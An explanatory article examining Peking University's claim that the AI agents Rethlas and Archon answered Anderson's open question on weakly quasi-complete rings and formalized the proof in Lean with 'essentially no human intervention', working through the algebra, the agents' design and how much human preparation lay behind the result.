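# The autonomy claim for Peking University's AI solution of Anderson's conjecture

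## The claim, the algebra question and the team

Commutative algebra is the branch of mathematics that studies rings, which are systems of objects, such as the whole numbers or the polynomials, that one can add, subtract and multiply under the familiar rules. On 4 April 2026 Bin Dong (Dong Bin in the Chinese order), a mathematician at Peking University, and a team of co-authors posted a preprint reporting that two artificial intelligence (AI) agents had settled an open question in this field. One agent, Rethlas, found the answer and wrote a proof. The other, Archon, rewrote the proof as code in which a computer can check every step. The team said the agents achieved this result with "essentially no human intervention".

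An agent here is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that runs in a loop with tools, memory and instructions so that it can work through a long task by itself. The word "essentially" allows for some human work, and the preprint records some. For instance, people downloaded paywalled articles for Archon. Press coverage soon dropped the word, as in DPEX Network's *Chinese AI solves decade-old maths problem in hours, with no human intervention*, and a story on Peking University's media page uses the phrase "without any human intervention". How much the original phrase covers depends on what people did before, during and after the agents' work, and following that work requires some algebra.

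### Anderson's question

Dan (D. D.) Anderson was a professor at the University of Iowa who died in 2022 at the age of 73, according to DPEX Network. His question appeared in *Open problems in commutative ring theory* (Cahen, Fontana and colleagues, 2013), a list that came out as a book chapter in 2014. Paul-Jean Cahen, Marco Fontana, Sophie Frisch and Sarah Glaz compiled it by asking the book's contributors and other specialists for problems, which they hoped would keep researchers "happily busy for many years". Some of the problems were long-standing conjectures, and others had only just come up. Problem 8a is whether weak quasi-completeness implies quasi-completeness for Noetherian local rings, and it grew out of Anderson's own article on the subject in the same book.

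An ideal is a part of a ring that is closed under addition and contains the product of any of its members with any element of the ring. The even numbers, for example, form an ideal in the whole numbers. A local ring has a single largest ideal other than the ring itself, usually written $M$, which contains all other such ideals. The fractions whose denominator is not divisible by 5 form a local ring, and its $M$ consists of those whose numerator is a multiple of 5. A ring is Noetherian, after Emmy Noether, if no chain of ideals in it can keep growing forever. Chains can still shrink forever, and Anderson asked about how they shrink.

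The ideal $M$ also gives a local ring a notion of distance. The products of $k$ members of $M$ generate an ideal, written $M^k$. In the ring of fractions, $M^k$ contains the fractions whose numerator is a multiple of $5^k$. Two elements are close together if their difference lies in $M^k$ for a large $k$.

Once a ring has distances, its sequences can have limits, and the ring may lack some of them. The numbers 2, 7, 57 and 182 begin a sequence whose successive differences are multiples of 5, 25, 125 and so on. Their squares, 4, 49, 3,249 and 33,124, are each one less than a multiple of 5, 25, 125 and 625 respectively, so in this distance the squares approach −1. The terms of the sequence get closer and closer together, but no fraction has the square −1, so the ring contains no limit for the sequence. Completion adds the missing limits to produce a larger ring, much as the real numbers are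 built from the fractions. A ring that already contains all its limits is complete.

Quasi-completeness asks for less. Let $R$ be a Noetherian local ring with largest ideal $M$. Then $R$ is quasi-complete if, for every decreasing sequence of ideals $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots$ and every natural number $k$, there is an index $s_k$ with

$$A_{s_k} \subseteq \Big(\bigcap_{n\geq 1} A_n\Big) + M^k .$$

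The intersection $\bigcap A_n$ is whatever remains in all of the ideals, however far the sequence goes. The formula requires the ideals to draw near to that remainder: from some point on, each of their members differs from a member of the remainder only by something in $M^k$. The ring is weakly quasi-complete if this holds for the sequences that leave nothing but zero, those with $\bigcap A_n = 0$. For them the condition shortens to

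$$A_{s_k} \subseteq M^k .$$

It may seem obvious that ideals which shrink to zero also become small. They need not. Take the polynomials in $X$ and $Y$ with rational coefficients, and allow division by any polynomial with a non-zero constant term. This gives a Noetherian local ring in which $M$ consists of everything that vanishes at the origin. Let $A_n$ contain those members of the ring that become divisible by $X^n$ when one puts the power series $e^X - 1$ in place of $Y$. The only element that lies in every $A_n$ is zero, because no polynomial relation holds between $X$ and $e^X$. Yet each $A_n$ contains the polynomial

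$$Y - X - \frac{X^2}{2} - \dots - \frac{X^{n-1}}{(n-1)!}$$

(which is $Y$ for $n=1$), and it is not in $M^2$ because it has terms of degree one. The ideals have zero intersection, but none of them is contained in $M^2$, so this ring is not even weakly quasi-complete.

Claude Chevalley proved in 1943 that every complete local ring of this kind is quasi-complete. The converse is false. The ring of fractions without 5 in the denominator is quasi-complete, since its only non-zero ideals are the ring itself and the powers of $M$, but it is not complete, because it has no square root of −1. Every quasi-complete ring is also weakly quasi-complete, because the weak condition covers fewer sequences. When the list appeared, nobody knew whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete.

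Anderson had shown that a ring is quasi-complete exactly when all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete. The quotient of a ring $R$ by an ideal $I$ is the ring that results from treating every member of $I$ as zero, so a sequence of ideals that leaves the remainder $I$ in $R$ leaves only zero in the quotient. Problem 8a therefore amounts to asking whether a weakly quasi-complete ring can have a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. Anderson had also shown that the two conditions coincide for one-dimensional Noetherian local domains, the algebraic relatives of curves, which ruled out the easiest candidates for such a ring.

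Rethlas's answer to the question was no. It found a ring that is weakly quasi-complete and has a quotient that is not.

### A question rather than a conjecture

Cahen and colleagues posed Problem 8a as a question, without recording a guess about the answer: "Is a weakly quasi-complete ring quasi-complete?" Many accounts of the result call this "Anderson's conjecture", but the conjecture they recorded is in Problem 8b. It concerns the polynomial ring of the example above, in two or more variables and over an arbitrary field of coefficients. Anderson conjectured that this ring is never weakly quasi-complete, and proved it for countable fields, such as the rational numbers. Farley proved it for all fields in *Quasi-completeness and Localizations of Polynomial Domains* in 2016, ten years before Rethlas existed, with a proof of about two pages.

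Saying that the AI "proved Anderson's conjecture" is misleading in two ways. It presents a question as a prediction, and it suggests that weak quasi-completeness implies quasi-completeness, when the result is a counterexample to that implication. ScienceBlogs' *KI findet Gegenbeispiel zu einer mathematischen Vermutung* (2026), a German post whose title means "AI finds counterexample to a mathematical conjecture", correctly reports a counterexample but still calls the question a conjecture.

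The team itself used the label "Anderson's conjecture", so bloggers and reporters did not invent it. In version 1 of the preprint, the team titled the appendix with the full argument "Mathematical Proof of Anderson's Conjecture", and it named the public code repository Anderson-Conjecture. A later version changes the appendix title to "Mathematical Proof of Anderson's Open Problem", which fits the source better. The old name remains in a companion paper of 29 May, *On Some Open Problems in Commutative Algebra Resolved by Rethlas*, where Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) put "Anderson's conjecture" in brackets beside Problem 8a, although their introduction describes a question that they answered in the negative.

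### The team, the agents and Lean

Mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, some from the company IQuest Research, wrote the preprint. Several had worked on software for mathematics before. In 2024 Guoxiong Gao, Haocheng Ju, Jiedong Jiang, Zihan Qin and Dong published a search engine for formal mathematics that Archon now uses, and in January 2026 Ju and Dong surveyed the field of AI for mathematics. Jiang and colleagues thank Ju, Gao, Dong and three others for their work on Rethlas. Two Chinese state programmes and the New Cornerstone Investigator Program helped pay for the project.

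Rethlas searches for proofs in ordinary mathematical language, using Matlas, the team's search engine for mathematical statements. Archon turns such a proof into Lean 4 code, using LeanSearch, the engine from 2024.

Lean 4 is a programming language for mathematics. Definitions, theorems and proofs are written as code, and the computer accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before it. Volunteers have built a shared library, Mathlib, of definitions and theorems already proved in Lean. Lean users can draw on Mathlib but must write anything it lacks themselves.

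Mathematicians seldom write proofs in this form. They usually write informal proofs, the kind journals print, which skip routine steps, cite theorems from other papers and rely on a knowledgeable reader to understand what phrases such as "and so on" stand for. Formalization means rewriting an informal proof as code that Lean accepts. It can take far longer than writing the informal proof, because the writer has to supply every skipped step.

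Lean gives a high degree of certainty about the proof's logic, but not about its meaning. If the code defined weak quasi-completeness incorrectly, Lean could still accept every step, and the result would be a correct proof of a different theorem. Someone has to compare the definitions and the final statement in the code with what Anderson asked. The team refers to this task at the end of the preprint, where it writes that the work left to people is mainly verifying "the semantic correctness of statements".

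### Several wordings and two versions

That remark is one of several descriptions of the humans' share of the work, which differ in strength and scope. The last row of the table comes from the companion paper, and the other rows come from the preprint.

| Wording | Version and place | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| "minimal human intervention" | Version 1, abstract | The framework as a whole |
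| "essentially no human involvement" | Later version, abstract on the listing page | Resolving the problem and verifying the proof in Lean, in one sentence |
| "essentially no human intervention" | Both versions, conclusion | Solving the problem and formalizing the proof, in one sentence |
| "fully autonomous" | Version 1, section on the formalization | Archon's work, apart from the download of paywalled articles |
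| "primarily verifying the semantic correctness of statements" | Both versions, end of the conclusion | The role that remains for people |
| "no human intervention" | Jiang and colleagues, abstract | Rethlas's informal proofs for eight problems, Anderson's among them |

Newspapers repeated the wording of the paper's conclusion, which is ambiguous. The team wrote that it had solved an open problem "and automatically formalized the proof with essentially no human intervention". The phrase "with essentially no human intervention" may apply only to the formalization. In that case, the sentence claims that Archon translated an existing informal proof into Lean almost without human help, but it doesn't cover how Rethlas found that proof. Or the phrase may apply to both the solution and the formalization, and so cover the whole path from Anderson's question to the checked code. The sentence in the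 abstract on the listing page is ambiguous in the same way.

The preprint's wording gives some support to the narrow reading. Its most specific statements about human work are about the formalization. There the team wrote that the "entire process" was fully autonomous, that the only intervention was downloading paywalled files, and that the person who did this needed no mathematical judgment. "Entire process" comes right after figures for Archon's running time and cost, so it most naturally means the formalization. The step-by-step account of Rethlas's discovery in version 1 contains no comparable statement about what people did or didn't do.

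But the team also made the wide claim. The closing paragraph of the conclusion, which describes the human role as minimal, covers both agents: Rethlas produces plausible proofs, and Archon formalizes them and fills in details. Jiang and colleagues were blunter about Rethlas's half. They dropped "essentially" and wrote of proofs "produced (with no human intervention)", which human experts then verified. It therefore seems fair to hold the team to the wide reading, although it documented the two halves unevenly, with its explicit list of human actions covering the formalization.

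The team wrote in the conclusion that Archon requires "only one or two individuals with mathematical background" and almost no expertise in formalization, a further qualification that the short phrases omit. This is much less labour than an ordinary formalization project requires, but people still operate the system.

The preprint's two versions also differ in content. Version 1, of 4 April, centres on the Anderson problem. The later version cites three papers from May 2026, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, so it dates from the end of that month at the earliest. It adds trials in which the two agents worked separately on other research problems. The mathematician Brian Conrad brought the team a problem about algebraic groups, discussed it with them and verified Rethlas's output. Jiahong Yu suggested another from $p$-adic Hodge theory, an area of number theory. There, mathematicians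 proposed half-formed conjectures, and Rethlas proved them, identified unnecessary assumptions and built counterexamples for when a key condition is missing. Archon formalized two further proofs, one without help and one after a one-sentence hint.

These additions show more open collaboration between people and agents than the Anderson case does. They do not change the claim about Anderson's problem, because the sentence with "essentially no human intervention" is the same in both conclusions.

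Trimming for space explains all the cuts to the abstract, which might otherwise look like a retreat from the autonomy claim. In the part of the original that ScienceBlogs reproduced ten days after the preprint appeared, Archon produces "fully formalized" Lean projects through "structured task decomposition". The abstract on the current listing page omits "fully", "structured" and the phrase "minimal human intervention". The preprint server limits the length of abstracts, and the team had new case studies to add. The current abstract keeps the stronger phrase, "essentially no human involvement".

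None of the wordings defines "intervention". A workable definition is anything a person does during a run that changes what the agent knows or does. Fetching a paywalled article for Archon counts, however little thought it takes, because it gave the agent a text that it could not get by itself. Choosing Anderson's question for Rethlas came before the run and comparing the finished code with the question came after it, so neither counts as intervention, although both are human work. Judging how much of the project the agents carried out alone therefore requires knowing, for every stage, what people prepared, what they did during the run and what they checked afterwards.

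## What people chose and built before the run

Before Rethlas could start on Anderson's question, people had to choose it, write it into a file, and build the agent and search engine that would work on it.

### The choice of problem

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, preprint of 4 April 2026) does not explain how the team came to Problem 8a. It says "We tasked Rethlas", so people, not the agent, chose the problem. They took it from the list by Cahen and colleagues. The list was a good source because specialists had already vouched that its questions were open and worth answering, and the entry for Problem 8a includes definitions, known results and references. A person can copy such an entry into a file without doing any new mathematics.

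The team went on to solve more problems from the same list. Jiang and colleagues record eight solved problems in their paper of 29 May. Six come from Cahen and colleagues (Problems 4a(i), 4a(ii), 8a, 21, 35 and 37b) and two from a survey of Boij–Söderberg theory by Daniel Erman and Steven Sam. That theory studies the tables of numbers that describe how algebraic objects called modules are built. The answer was yes for Problems 35 and 37b and no for the other six. Eight is a slightly generous count, because one counterexample settles both parts of Problem 4a. The two parts ask whether two properties of a ring carry over to a larger ring built from that ring and a group. Any ring with the property in part (ii) also has the property in part (i), so a ring that lacks the property in part (i) lacks both.

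The team, whose GitHub account is frenzymath, also keeps a public collection of the agent's outputs called *Rethlas Results*. It adds work on two analysis problems posed by Haïm Brezis and lists eleven further papers whose authors used Rethlas to solve or help with research problems. One of these papers gives a counterexample to a "Problem 19" on integer-valued polynomial rings. Judging by its number and subject, this problem is probably another from the list by Cahen and colleagues.

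Neither Jiang and colleagues nor the front page of the collection gives the number of problems on which people started Rethlas, the number of runs for each, or a single failure. Without those numbers, a success says little about how reliable the agent is. Suppose an agent solves any given problem with probability $p$, and people try it once on each of $n$ problems. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

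$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

The list's numbering goes up to at least 37. An agent that solves only one problem in twenty would have an 85% chance of solving at least one of 37. Someone who heard only about that success could wrongly conclude that the agent solves every problem it is given.

Six solutions from one list are better evidence than one. If the team ran each problem once, an agent with a 5% chance of solving each problem would have only about a 1% chance of solving six or more of 37. But the team may have run each problem several times. Ten runs per problem would raise the agent's chance on each to 40%, making six solutions unsurprising. Tests with a fixed set of problems avoid this difficulty because readers can see the failures as well as the successes. Ju and colleagues cite one such test, First Proof, which consists of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but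 not yet released. Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, solved six of the ten.

One valid counterexample is enough to answer Anderson's question, so the missing numbers do not weaken the answer. Without them, though, readers cannot tell how much human work it took. Rethlas checks its own proofs and rejects those it finds faulty, so a failed run may use only computing time. But if a wrong proof passes the check, a mathematician has to read it and find the error. If the team discarded many such proofs before reaching the good ones, people did a good deal of sorting that the published results do not show.

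### The wording of the task

In both versions of the preprint, Ju and colleagues wrote that they set Rethlas to "exploring both possibilities": that weak quasi-completeness always implies quasi-completeness, or that a counterexample exists. The raw output in the appendix of the later version does not quite fit that description. Its main theorem opens with background on Problem 8, including reference numbers from a longer bibliography. It ends with "Prove that there exists a weakly quasi-complete ring that is not quasi-complete," so at some point between the list and the output, the open question was changed to an instruction to prove one answer.

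The team may have written two problem files, one for each answer, and started a run on each. If so, it did explore both possibilities, and the appendix contains the output of the successful run. Alternatively, the team may have written one neutral file, and the agent may have rewritten the last sentence after settling on a counterexample. A third possibility is that a person came to suspect, perhaps from an earlier run, that the answer was no, and wrote the instruction for that reason.

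Rethlas's design gives some support to the idea that the agent rewrote its goal. The lecture notes *Natural-Language Proof Systems*, from a course on AI for mathematics at Xiamen University Malaysia, describe the published code. The agent reads the problem from a text file, assembles a full proof, and sends a statement and the proof to a program that checks the proof against the statement. The program can check a proof only against a claim, so the agent has a reason to turn an open question into one.

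But most of the evidence suggests that the instruction was already in the file:

- Rethlas wrote the statements of three lemmas in the same output, and all of them are plain assertions. The main theorem is the only statement phrased as a command, which is how a person addresses an agent.
- The proof appeals to "the criterion quoted in the problem statement itself", so at least the background passage came from the input.
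- Jiang and colleagues, who set out to record the precise statement of each problem, print Anderson's as an instruction to prove and the other seven as questions.
- Version 1 of the preprint describes the search as starting from "the initial problem stated in Theorem 1", and Theorem 1 asserts that a counterexample exists.
- In the later version, the raw proof for the problem about algebraic groups opens with "We prove that the displayed map is injective; hence there is no counterexample." That reads like a reply to a request for either a proof or a counterexample, which suggests that Rethlas could leave a neutral task as it was.

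The most likely explanation is that there were two files, one for each direction, because that fits both this evidence and the team's own description. The original problem file and the run logs would show whether this is right, but the front page of the results collection describes only outputs.

The explanations differ in how much the agent decided. The autonomy claim is strongest if Rethlas rewrote a neutral question, because it then decided by itself which answer to pursue. If people wrote two files, one for each answer, they needed no opinion about which was right and could write the second file in a minute, but the agent never had to choose. In one run it received the true statement to prove and spent no effort on the false one, and the answer was determined by which proof passed the check. At least one other run must then have ended without a valid proof, and that run belongs in the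 missing count of attempts. If a person guessed the answer and wrote only that file, the agent received mathematical judgment along with its task. It still had to find a counterexample, but it already knew to look for one.

The problem statement also supplied two of the four outside results the proof depends on. One is Anderson's quotient test, which shows that a ring is not quasi-complete if even one of its quotients is not weakly quasi-complete.

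The other is a criterion for recognizing a bad quotient. A domain is a ring in which the product of two non-zero elements is never zero. Anderson proved that a one-dimensional Noetherian local domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when its completion is also a domain. Consider the curve $y^2 = x^2(1+x)$, which crosses itself at the origin. The polynomial functions on this curve, with division allowed by any that are non-zero at the origin, form a domain. In the completion, $1+x$ has a square root, the power series $1 + \frac{x}{2} - \frac{x^2}{8} + \dots$, and the equation of the curve splits:

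$$y^2 - x^2(1+x) = \big(y - x\sqrt{1+x}\big)\big(y + x\sqrt{1+x}\big) = 0 .$$

Both factors are nonzero but their product is zero, so the completion is not a domain and the ring is not weakly quasi-complete. Rethlas used the same criterion to show that a quotient of the ring it constructed is not weakly quasi-complete.

These two facts are part of the problem's published background, not hints from the team, and any mathematician who opened the list would have had them too. They still affect how much credit the agent's search deserves. In version 1, Ju and colleagues present the reduction to a bad quotient as a result of Rethlas's first searches, but it follows immediately from the test by quotients, which was in the problem file. Rethlas had to find the other two results itself, Farley's criterion for weak quasi-completeness and a theorem by David Jensen that provides the ring.

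### The design of Rethlas

Rethlas runs on GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The team did not train a model for this work, but it wrote instructions for GPT-5.4 and built search tools, a memory and a procedure for checking proofs.

The instructions center on seven "skills", which Ju and colleagues say they distilled from how mathematicians tackle research problems.

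| Skill | When the agent uses it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Construct toy examples | Its reasoning has stalled | Builds simple cases that satisfy both the assumptions and the conclusion, and looks for patterns |
| Construct counterexamples | A claim looks doubtful | Looks for a case where the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails |
| Search relevant results | It needs a theorem, an example or background | Finds results, compares their definitions with its own, and studies their proofs for methods |
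| Propose subgoal decomposition plans | It has learned enough from examples, searches and earlier attempts | Breaks the problem into smaller claims |
| Direct proving | It has at least one plan | Tries to prove the claims in each plan and notes where it gets stuck |
| Recursive proving | No plan has fully worked | Starts several subagents in parallel, each with one plan and the known difficulties |
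| Identify key failures | The subagents have failed too | Looks for common causes and uses them in the next round of plans |

None of the skills is specific to rings or any other branch of mathematics. The team didn't prescribe an order for using them, but instructed the agent to assess its progress and choose what to do next. The skills are like the advice a supervisor gives a student, such as to try a small case or to ask why three approaches failed at the same point, except that the team wrote the advice once, before the run.

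Rethlas divides its work between two subagents. One generates a proof, and the other checks it line by line for skipped steps, unused assumptions and cited theorems that do not exist or do not apply. According to *Natural-Language Proof Systems*, the checker may accept a proof only if it finds no critical errors and no gaps. Otherwise it returns a report with suggested repairs, and the generator revises the proof. The team thus automated the work of reading drafts and sending them back, which a person would otherwise have to do during the run.

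The automatic check can miss errors, and because both subagents use the same model, they may miss the same ones. On the algebraic groups problem, for which the team switched to GPT-5.5, the checker missed two errors in the finished proof. Experts who read the proof corrected the definition of one object and replaced a theorem cited in support of one step, and the result still held.

The agent also keeps a memory because a long search produces more text than a model can handle at once. The published code sorts the entries under ten headings, including examples, counterexamples, subgoals, failed paths and reports from the checker. The agent adds entries as it works and can search them later, so it can avoid retrying ideas that have already failed.

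Besides the problem file, people can give the published version of Rethlas a folder of papers on the problem, which the agent reads before it searches elsewhere. A well-chosen folder could be a strong hint. Ju and colleagues do not mention such a folder for Anderson's problem, and they say Rethlas found the relevant papers through its searches.

It is hard to determine how much this design contributed, because the team reports no run of GPT-5.4 on the problem without it. The nearest comparison is GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger variant that the team used through OpenAI's website. It produced a different but valid counterexample, based on a ring that the Japanese algebraist Masayoshi Nagata had constructed for another purpose. So a commercial product could answer Anderson's question without the team's skills or its theorem search. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the web version is itself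 an agentic system, and its answer refers to "the criterion you quoted", so it too started from a statement that included the test by quotients. The team also added the comparison only in the later version of the preprint. If it ran the comparison after 4 April, the answer to Anderson's question was already on the internet.

The algebraic groups problem gave the opposite result. Rethlas with GPT-5.5 proved the theorem, while GPT-5.5 Pro on the web produced a wrong proof. It produced another wrong proof after the team first gave it three special cases. Two problems are too few for a general conclusion, but they suggest that the design matters more for some problems than for others, and that Anderson's conjecture did not strictly need it.

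### Matlas

Ju and colleagues credit Matlas, the search engine for mathematical statements, with most of Rethlas's success. The version used for the Anderson result contained about 13.6 million definitions, theorems, examples and remarks, which the team had extracted from papers on the preprint server arXiv.

An ordinary search engine works largely by matching words, which is a handicap in mathematics, where two fields may use different names for the same thing. Matlas compares meanings instead, or at least a numerical stand-in for them. A language model converts each statement into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that statements with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. When the agent submits a query, Matlas converts it in the same way and looks for the stored vectors closest to it in direction. The measure of closeness between a query $u$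 and a statement $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. An agent can submit an unproven statement and receive the known results that most resemble it. The team instructed Rethlas to query Matlas first, then use general web search for background or to follow up references.

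In the later version, Ju and colleagues write that Matlas played "a crucial role" in the discovery of Jensen's theorem, without which this particular proof would not exist. That role may have been indirect, because the raw output lists "none" as the arXiv number of Jensen's paper. If that entry is right, a collection drawn from arXiv would not have contained the theorem, and Matlas more likely found related papers that led the agent to it. The team did not report how Rethlas performs on this problem without Matlas. Matlas evidently helped Rethlas find its counterexample, but GPT-5.4 Pro found a different one without Matlas.

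Anyone who repeats the experiment today may have to use a different library. The April version was an internal test system that the team planned to retire. Its replacement covers 8.51 million statements from 435,000 journal papers and more than 1,900 textbooks, and expands many of the statements so that they make sense outside their original context.

### Whether preparation counts as intervention

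None of this counts as intervention, because it all happened before the run. One can object to defining intervention by its timing, since an instruction to look for a counterexample when a claim seems doubtful has the same effect whether a mathematician types it during the run or saves it in a file the week before. The team itself gives the most credit for its success to a search engine that people built from theorems that people proved. A newspaper reader who sees "no human intervention" is unlikely to think of this earlier human work.

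But people do not usually hold each other to such a strict standard. Colleagues say that a mathematician solved a problem alone even though he or she had teachers and used a library. If general tools and training counted as intervention, so would the human writing that GPT-5.4 learned from. No AI system could then be called autonomous, and the word would no longer distinguish an agent that needs a hint every hour from one that needs none.

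A more useful test is whether people would have prepared the same thing for a different problem. The skills, the memory, the checker and Matlas pass this test. Nothing in their published descriptions is specific to Anderson's question, and mathematicians have since used Rethlas in analysis and algebraic geometry as well as commutative algebra, so it is reasonable to treat them as equipment. However, if the team had rewritten a skill because Rethlas got stuck on Anderson's problem, and had then started it again, the change would have been help with that problem, even if it looked like a general improvement. Nothing suggests that this happened, but only a log of earlier runs could rule it out, and that record is missing.

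The choice of problem and the wording of the file fail the test because people made both for this problem alone. The choice matters mainly for judging reliability. The wording matters more for autonomy because, if a person wrote the file's last sentence, that person told Rethlas which of the two answers to prove.

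## How the counterexample was found in 45 minutes

Rethlas found its counterexample in 45 minutes. In version 1 of the preprint, the team summarizes the run in five steps, which begin with a search for the problem itself and end with a proof that the checking subagent accepted.

### From the question to formal fibers

Rethlas first searched for the problem statement and the works it refers to. It found the list of open problems and the article in which Farley (2016) proved Anderson's conjecture about polynomial rings. It now had a specific ring $S$ that fails the weak condition, the two-variable ring of that conjecture. Any weakly quasi-complete ring with $S$ as a quotient would answer Anderson's question.

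Rethlas then searched Matlas for such a ring, using as its query the unproven claim that some weakly quasi-complete local ring has a quotient isomorphic to $S$, meaning identical to $S$ apart from the names of the elements. The results included *Completely Controlling the Dimensions of Formal Fiber Rings at Prime Ideals* (2016), by Sarah Fleming, Lena Ji, Susan Loepp and three others. The paper is about formal fibers, which relate the prime ideals of a ring to those of its completion.

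An ideal is prime if it is not the whole ring and contains a product only when it contains at least one of the factors. In the whole numbers, the multiples of 5 form a prime ideal, but the multiples of 6 do not, because 2 × 3 is a multiple of 6 and neither 2 nor 3 is. Each prime ideal $P$ of a completion has a counterpart in the original ring $R$, the prime ideal $P \cap R$, which consists of the elements of $P$ that are in $R$. The formal fiber over a prime ideal of $R$ is the set of all prime ideals of the completion with that counterpart. If $R$ is a domain, zero is a prime ideal, and the fiber over it, called the generic formal fiber, consists of the prime ideals of the completion that contain no element of $R$ except zero.

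The ring $S$ has many such ideals. For example, if the coefficients are rational, its completion consists of all power series in $X$ and $Y$, and the multiples of $Y - (e^X - 1)$ form a prime ideal that contains no non-zero polynomial.

The theorem of Fleming and colleagues could not provide Rethlas's eventual counterexample, because it starts from a complete ring with unique factorization and Rethlas's proof needs one without it. But Rethlas noted that this line of research might be useful and drafted three plans.

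Plan A was to enlarge $S$ by adding elements whose products with one another are zero. Treating the additions as zero gives $S$ back, so $S$ is a quotient of the larger ring, and Rethlas hoped to make that ring weakly quasi-complete. The team reports only that several attempts made no clear progress. In the simplest case it is easy to see why. Add one element $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^2 = 0$, so that the new ring consists of all $s + t\varepsilon$ with $s$ and $t$ in $S$. Let $I_n$ be ideals of $S$ that shrink to zero without becoming small. Then the sets

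$$I_n\varepsilon = \{\, t\varepsilon : t \in I_n \,\}$$

are ideals of the new ring that also shrink to zero without becoming small. The defect of $S$ reappears in the added part.

Plan C, which also failed, combined $S$ with a larger, weakly quasi-complete ring. Rethlas considered the sums of an element of $S$ and an element of the larger ring's maximal ideal, and tried to show that the extra elements forced shrinking ideals to become small.

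Under Plan B, Rethlas would build a weakly quasi-complete domain by controlling its formal fibers, then take the quotient by a non-prime ideal and look for an obvious defect in the quotient's completion. The plan did not name a theorem that would provide the domain.

During these attempts Rethlas kept looking into work on local rings and their completions and came across the theorem it needed. In *Completions of UFDs with Semi-Local Formal Fibers*, Jensen (2006) constructed rings with a prescribed completion and a prescribed generic formal fiber. This work was closely connected to the paper Matlas had returned, since Jensen's proof follows a 1997 construction by Loepp, who co-wrote that paper.

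Rethlas replaced Plan B with a more specific Plan D. It chose a complete ring $T$ to which Jensen's theorem applies. It also replaced the non-prime ideal used for the quotient with one that is prime in the new ring but not in $T$. The quotient is then a domain, so Anderson's criterion for one-dimensional domains applies to it. Rethlas worked out the details and wrote a proof that states the results it cites in full, and the checker accepted it.

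### A cone without unique factorization

The complete ring that Rethlas chose is

$$T = \mathbb{C}[[x,y,z]]/(x^2 - yz).$$

The elements of $T$ are power series in $x$, $y$ and $z$ with complex coefficients, where $x^2 = yz$. This equation describes a cone, and $T$ is the ring of power series at its tip.

Substituting $x = uv$, $y = u^2$ and $z = v^2$ makes $T$ easier to picture. Both $x^2$ and $yz$ become $u^2v^2$, and $T$ becomes the ring of power series in $u$ and $v$ whose terms all have even degree. It is a domain, because two non-zero power series never have the product zero. But factorization in $T$ is not unique:

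$$u^2 \cdot v^2 = uv \cdot uv .$$

The factors $u^2$, $v^2$ and $uv$ do not split further in $T$, because $u$ and $v$ have odd degree and do not belong to $T$.

The proof depends on the ideal $Q$ generated by $x$ and $y$, which consists of the members of $T$ divisible by $u$. $Q$ is prime because $u$ divides a product of power series only if it divides one of the factors. It has height one, which means the zero ideal is the only prime ideal strictly inside it.

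However, $Q$ is not principal, meaning that it does not consist of the multiples of a single element. Such an element would have to divide both $u^2$ and $uv$. It could have no constant term, and elements of $T$ have no terms of degree one, so the lowest-degree terms of this element would have degree two. Together, those terms would have to be a constant multiple of both $u^2$ and $uv$, which is impossible.

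Geometrically, $Q$ represents the line on the cone where $x$ and $y$ are both zero. Setting $y = 0$ turns $x^2 = yz$ into $x^2 = 0$, so the plane $y = 0$ touches the cone along this line, and the equation $y = 0$ alone gives the line counted twice rather than once.

### Jensen's theorem

Rethlas's construction required a ring $A$ inside $T$ whose completion is $T$. Every non-zero prime ideal of $T$ had to contain a non-zero element of $A$, so that the generic formal fiber would consist of the zero ideal alone. The ring $A$ also had to be a unique factorization domain (UFD), a domain in which every non-zero, non-invertible element is a product of primes in essentially one way.

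Earlier theorems provided only part of this. Heitmann's *Characterization of completions of unique factorization domains* (1993) determined which complete local rings are completions of UFDs, but did not prescribe the generic formal fiber. Charters and Loepp's *Semilocal Generic Formal Fibers* (2004) prescribed the fiber, but for domains that need not have unique factorization. Loepp's 1997 theorem does produce UFDs, but as Jensen states it, the largest ideals in the fiber must be non-zero, and Rethlas was looking for a fiber containing only the zero ideal.

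Jensen's Corollary 2.4 covers this case. Let $T$ be a complete local ring with largest ideal $M$, and suppose that $T$ and $T/M$ have equally many elements. For a prime ideal $P$ of $T$, there is a local UFD with completion $T$ whose generic formal fiber has $P$ as its only maximal member if and only if $T$ is a field or a discrete valuation ring (a particularly simple one-dimensional ring) and $P$ is zero, or $T$ has depth at least two and

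1. $P$ is not $M$, and it contains every associated prime of $T$ (in a domain, zero is the only one);
2. $P$ contains no non-zero element of the subring that the number 1 generates;
3. $P$ contains every prime ideal $J$ for which $\operatorname{ht}(J) > \operatorname{depth}(T_J) = 1$, where $\operatorname{ht}(J)$ is the height of $J$ and $T_J$ is the ring obtained from $T$ by allowing division by everything outside $J$.

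Rethlas applied this with $P = 0$. Conditions 1 and 2 then hold at once, because $T$ is a domain and not a field.

The size requirement holds because $T/M$ is the field of complex numbers, and a power series is given by an infinite list of complex numbers, one for each term. There are as many such lists as there are complex numbers. Rethlas stated this without proof, and Archon later had to supply the proof.

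Depth is the greatest number of elements of $M$ that one can set to zero one after another, where no element is a zero divisor once the earlier ones have been set to zero. A zero divisor is an element that gives zero when multiplied by some non-zero element. In $T$ one can start with $y$, since $T$ is a domain and so has no zero divisors apart from zero. Setting $y$ to zero leaves the power series in $x$ and $z$ with $x^2 = 0$, in which $z$ is not a zero divisor, so $T$ has depth at least two. Depth cannot exceed dimension, and $T$ has dimension two, so its depth is exactly two. This makes $T$ a Cohen–Macaulay ring, which is a ring whose depth equals its dimension.

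Jensen calls condition 3 "by far the most difficult to check", but it holds in any ring that satisfies Serre's condition (S2). Every Cohen–Macaulay ring satisfies (S2), because its height and depth agree at every prime ideal and no $J$ of the troublesome kind exists.

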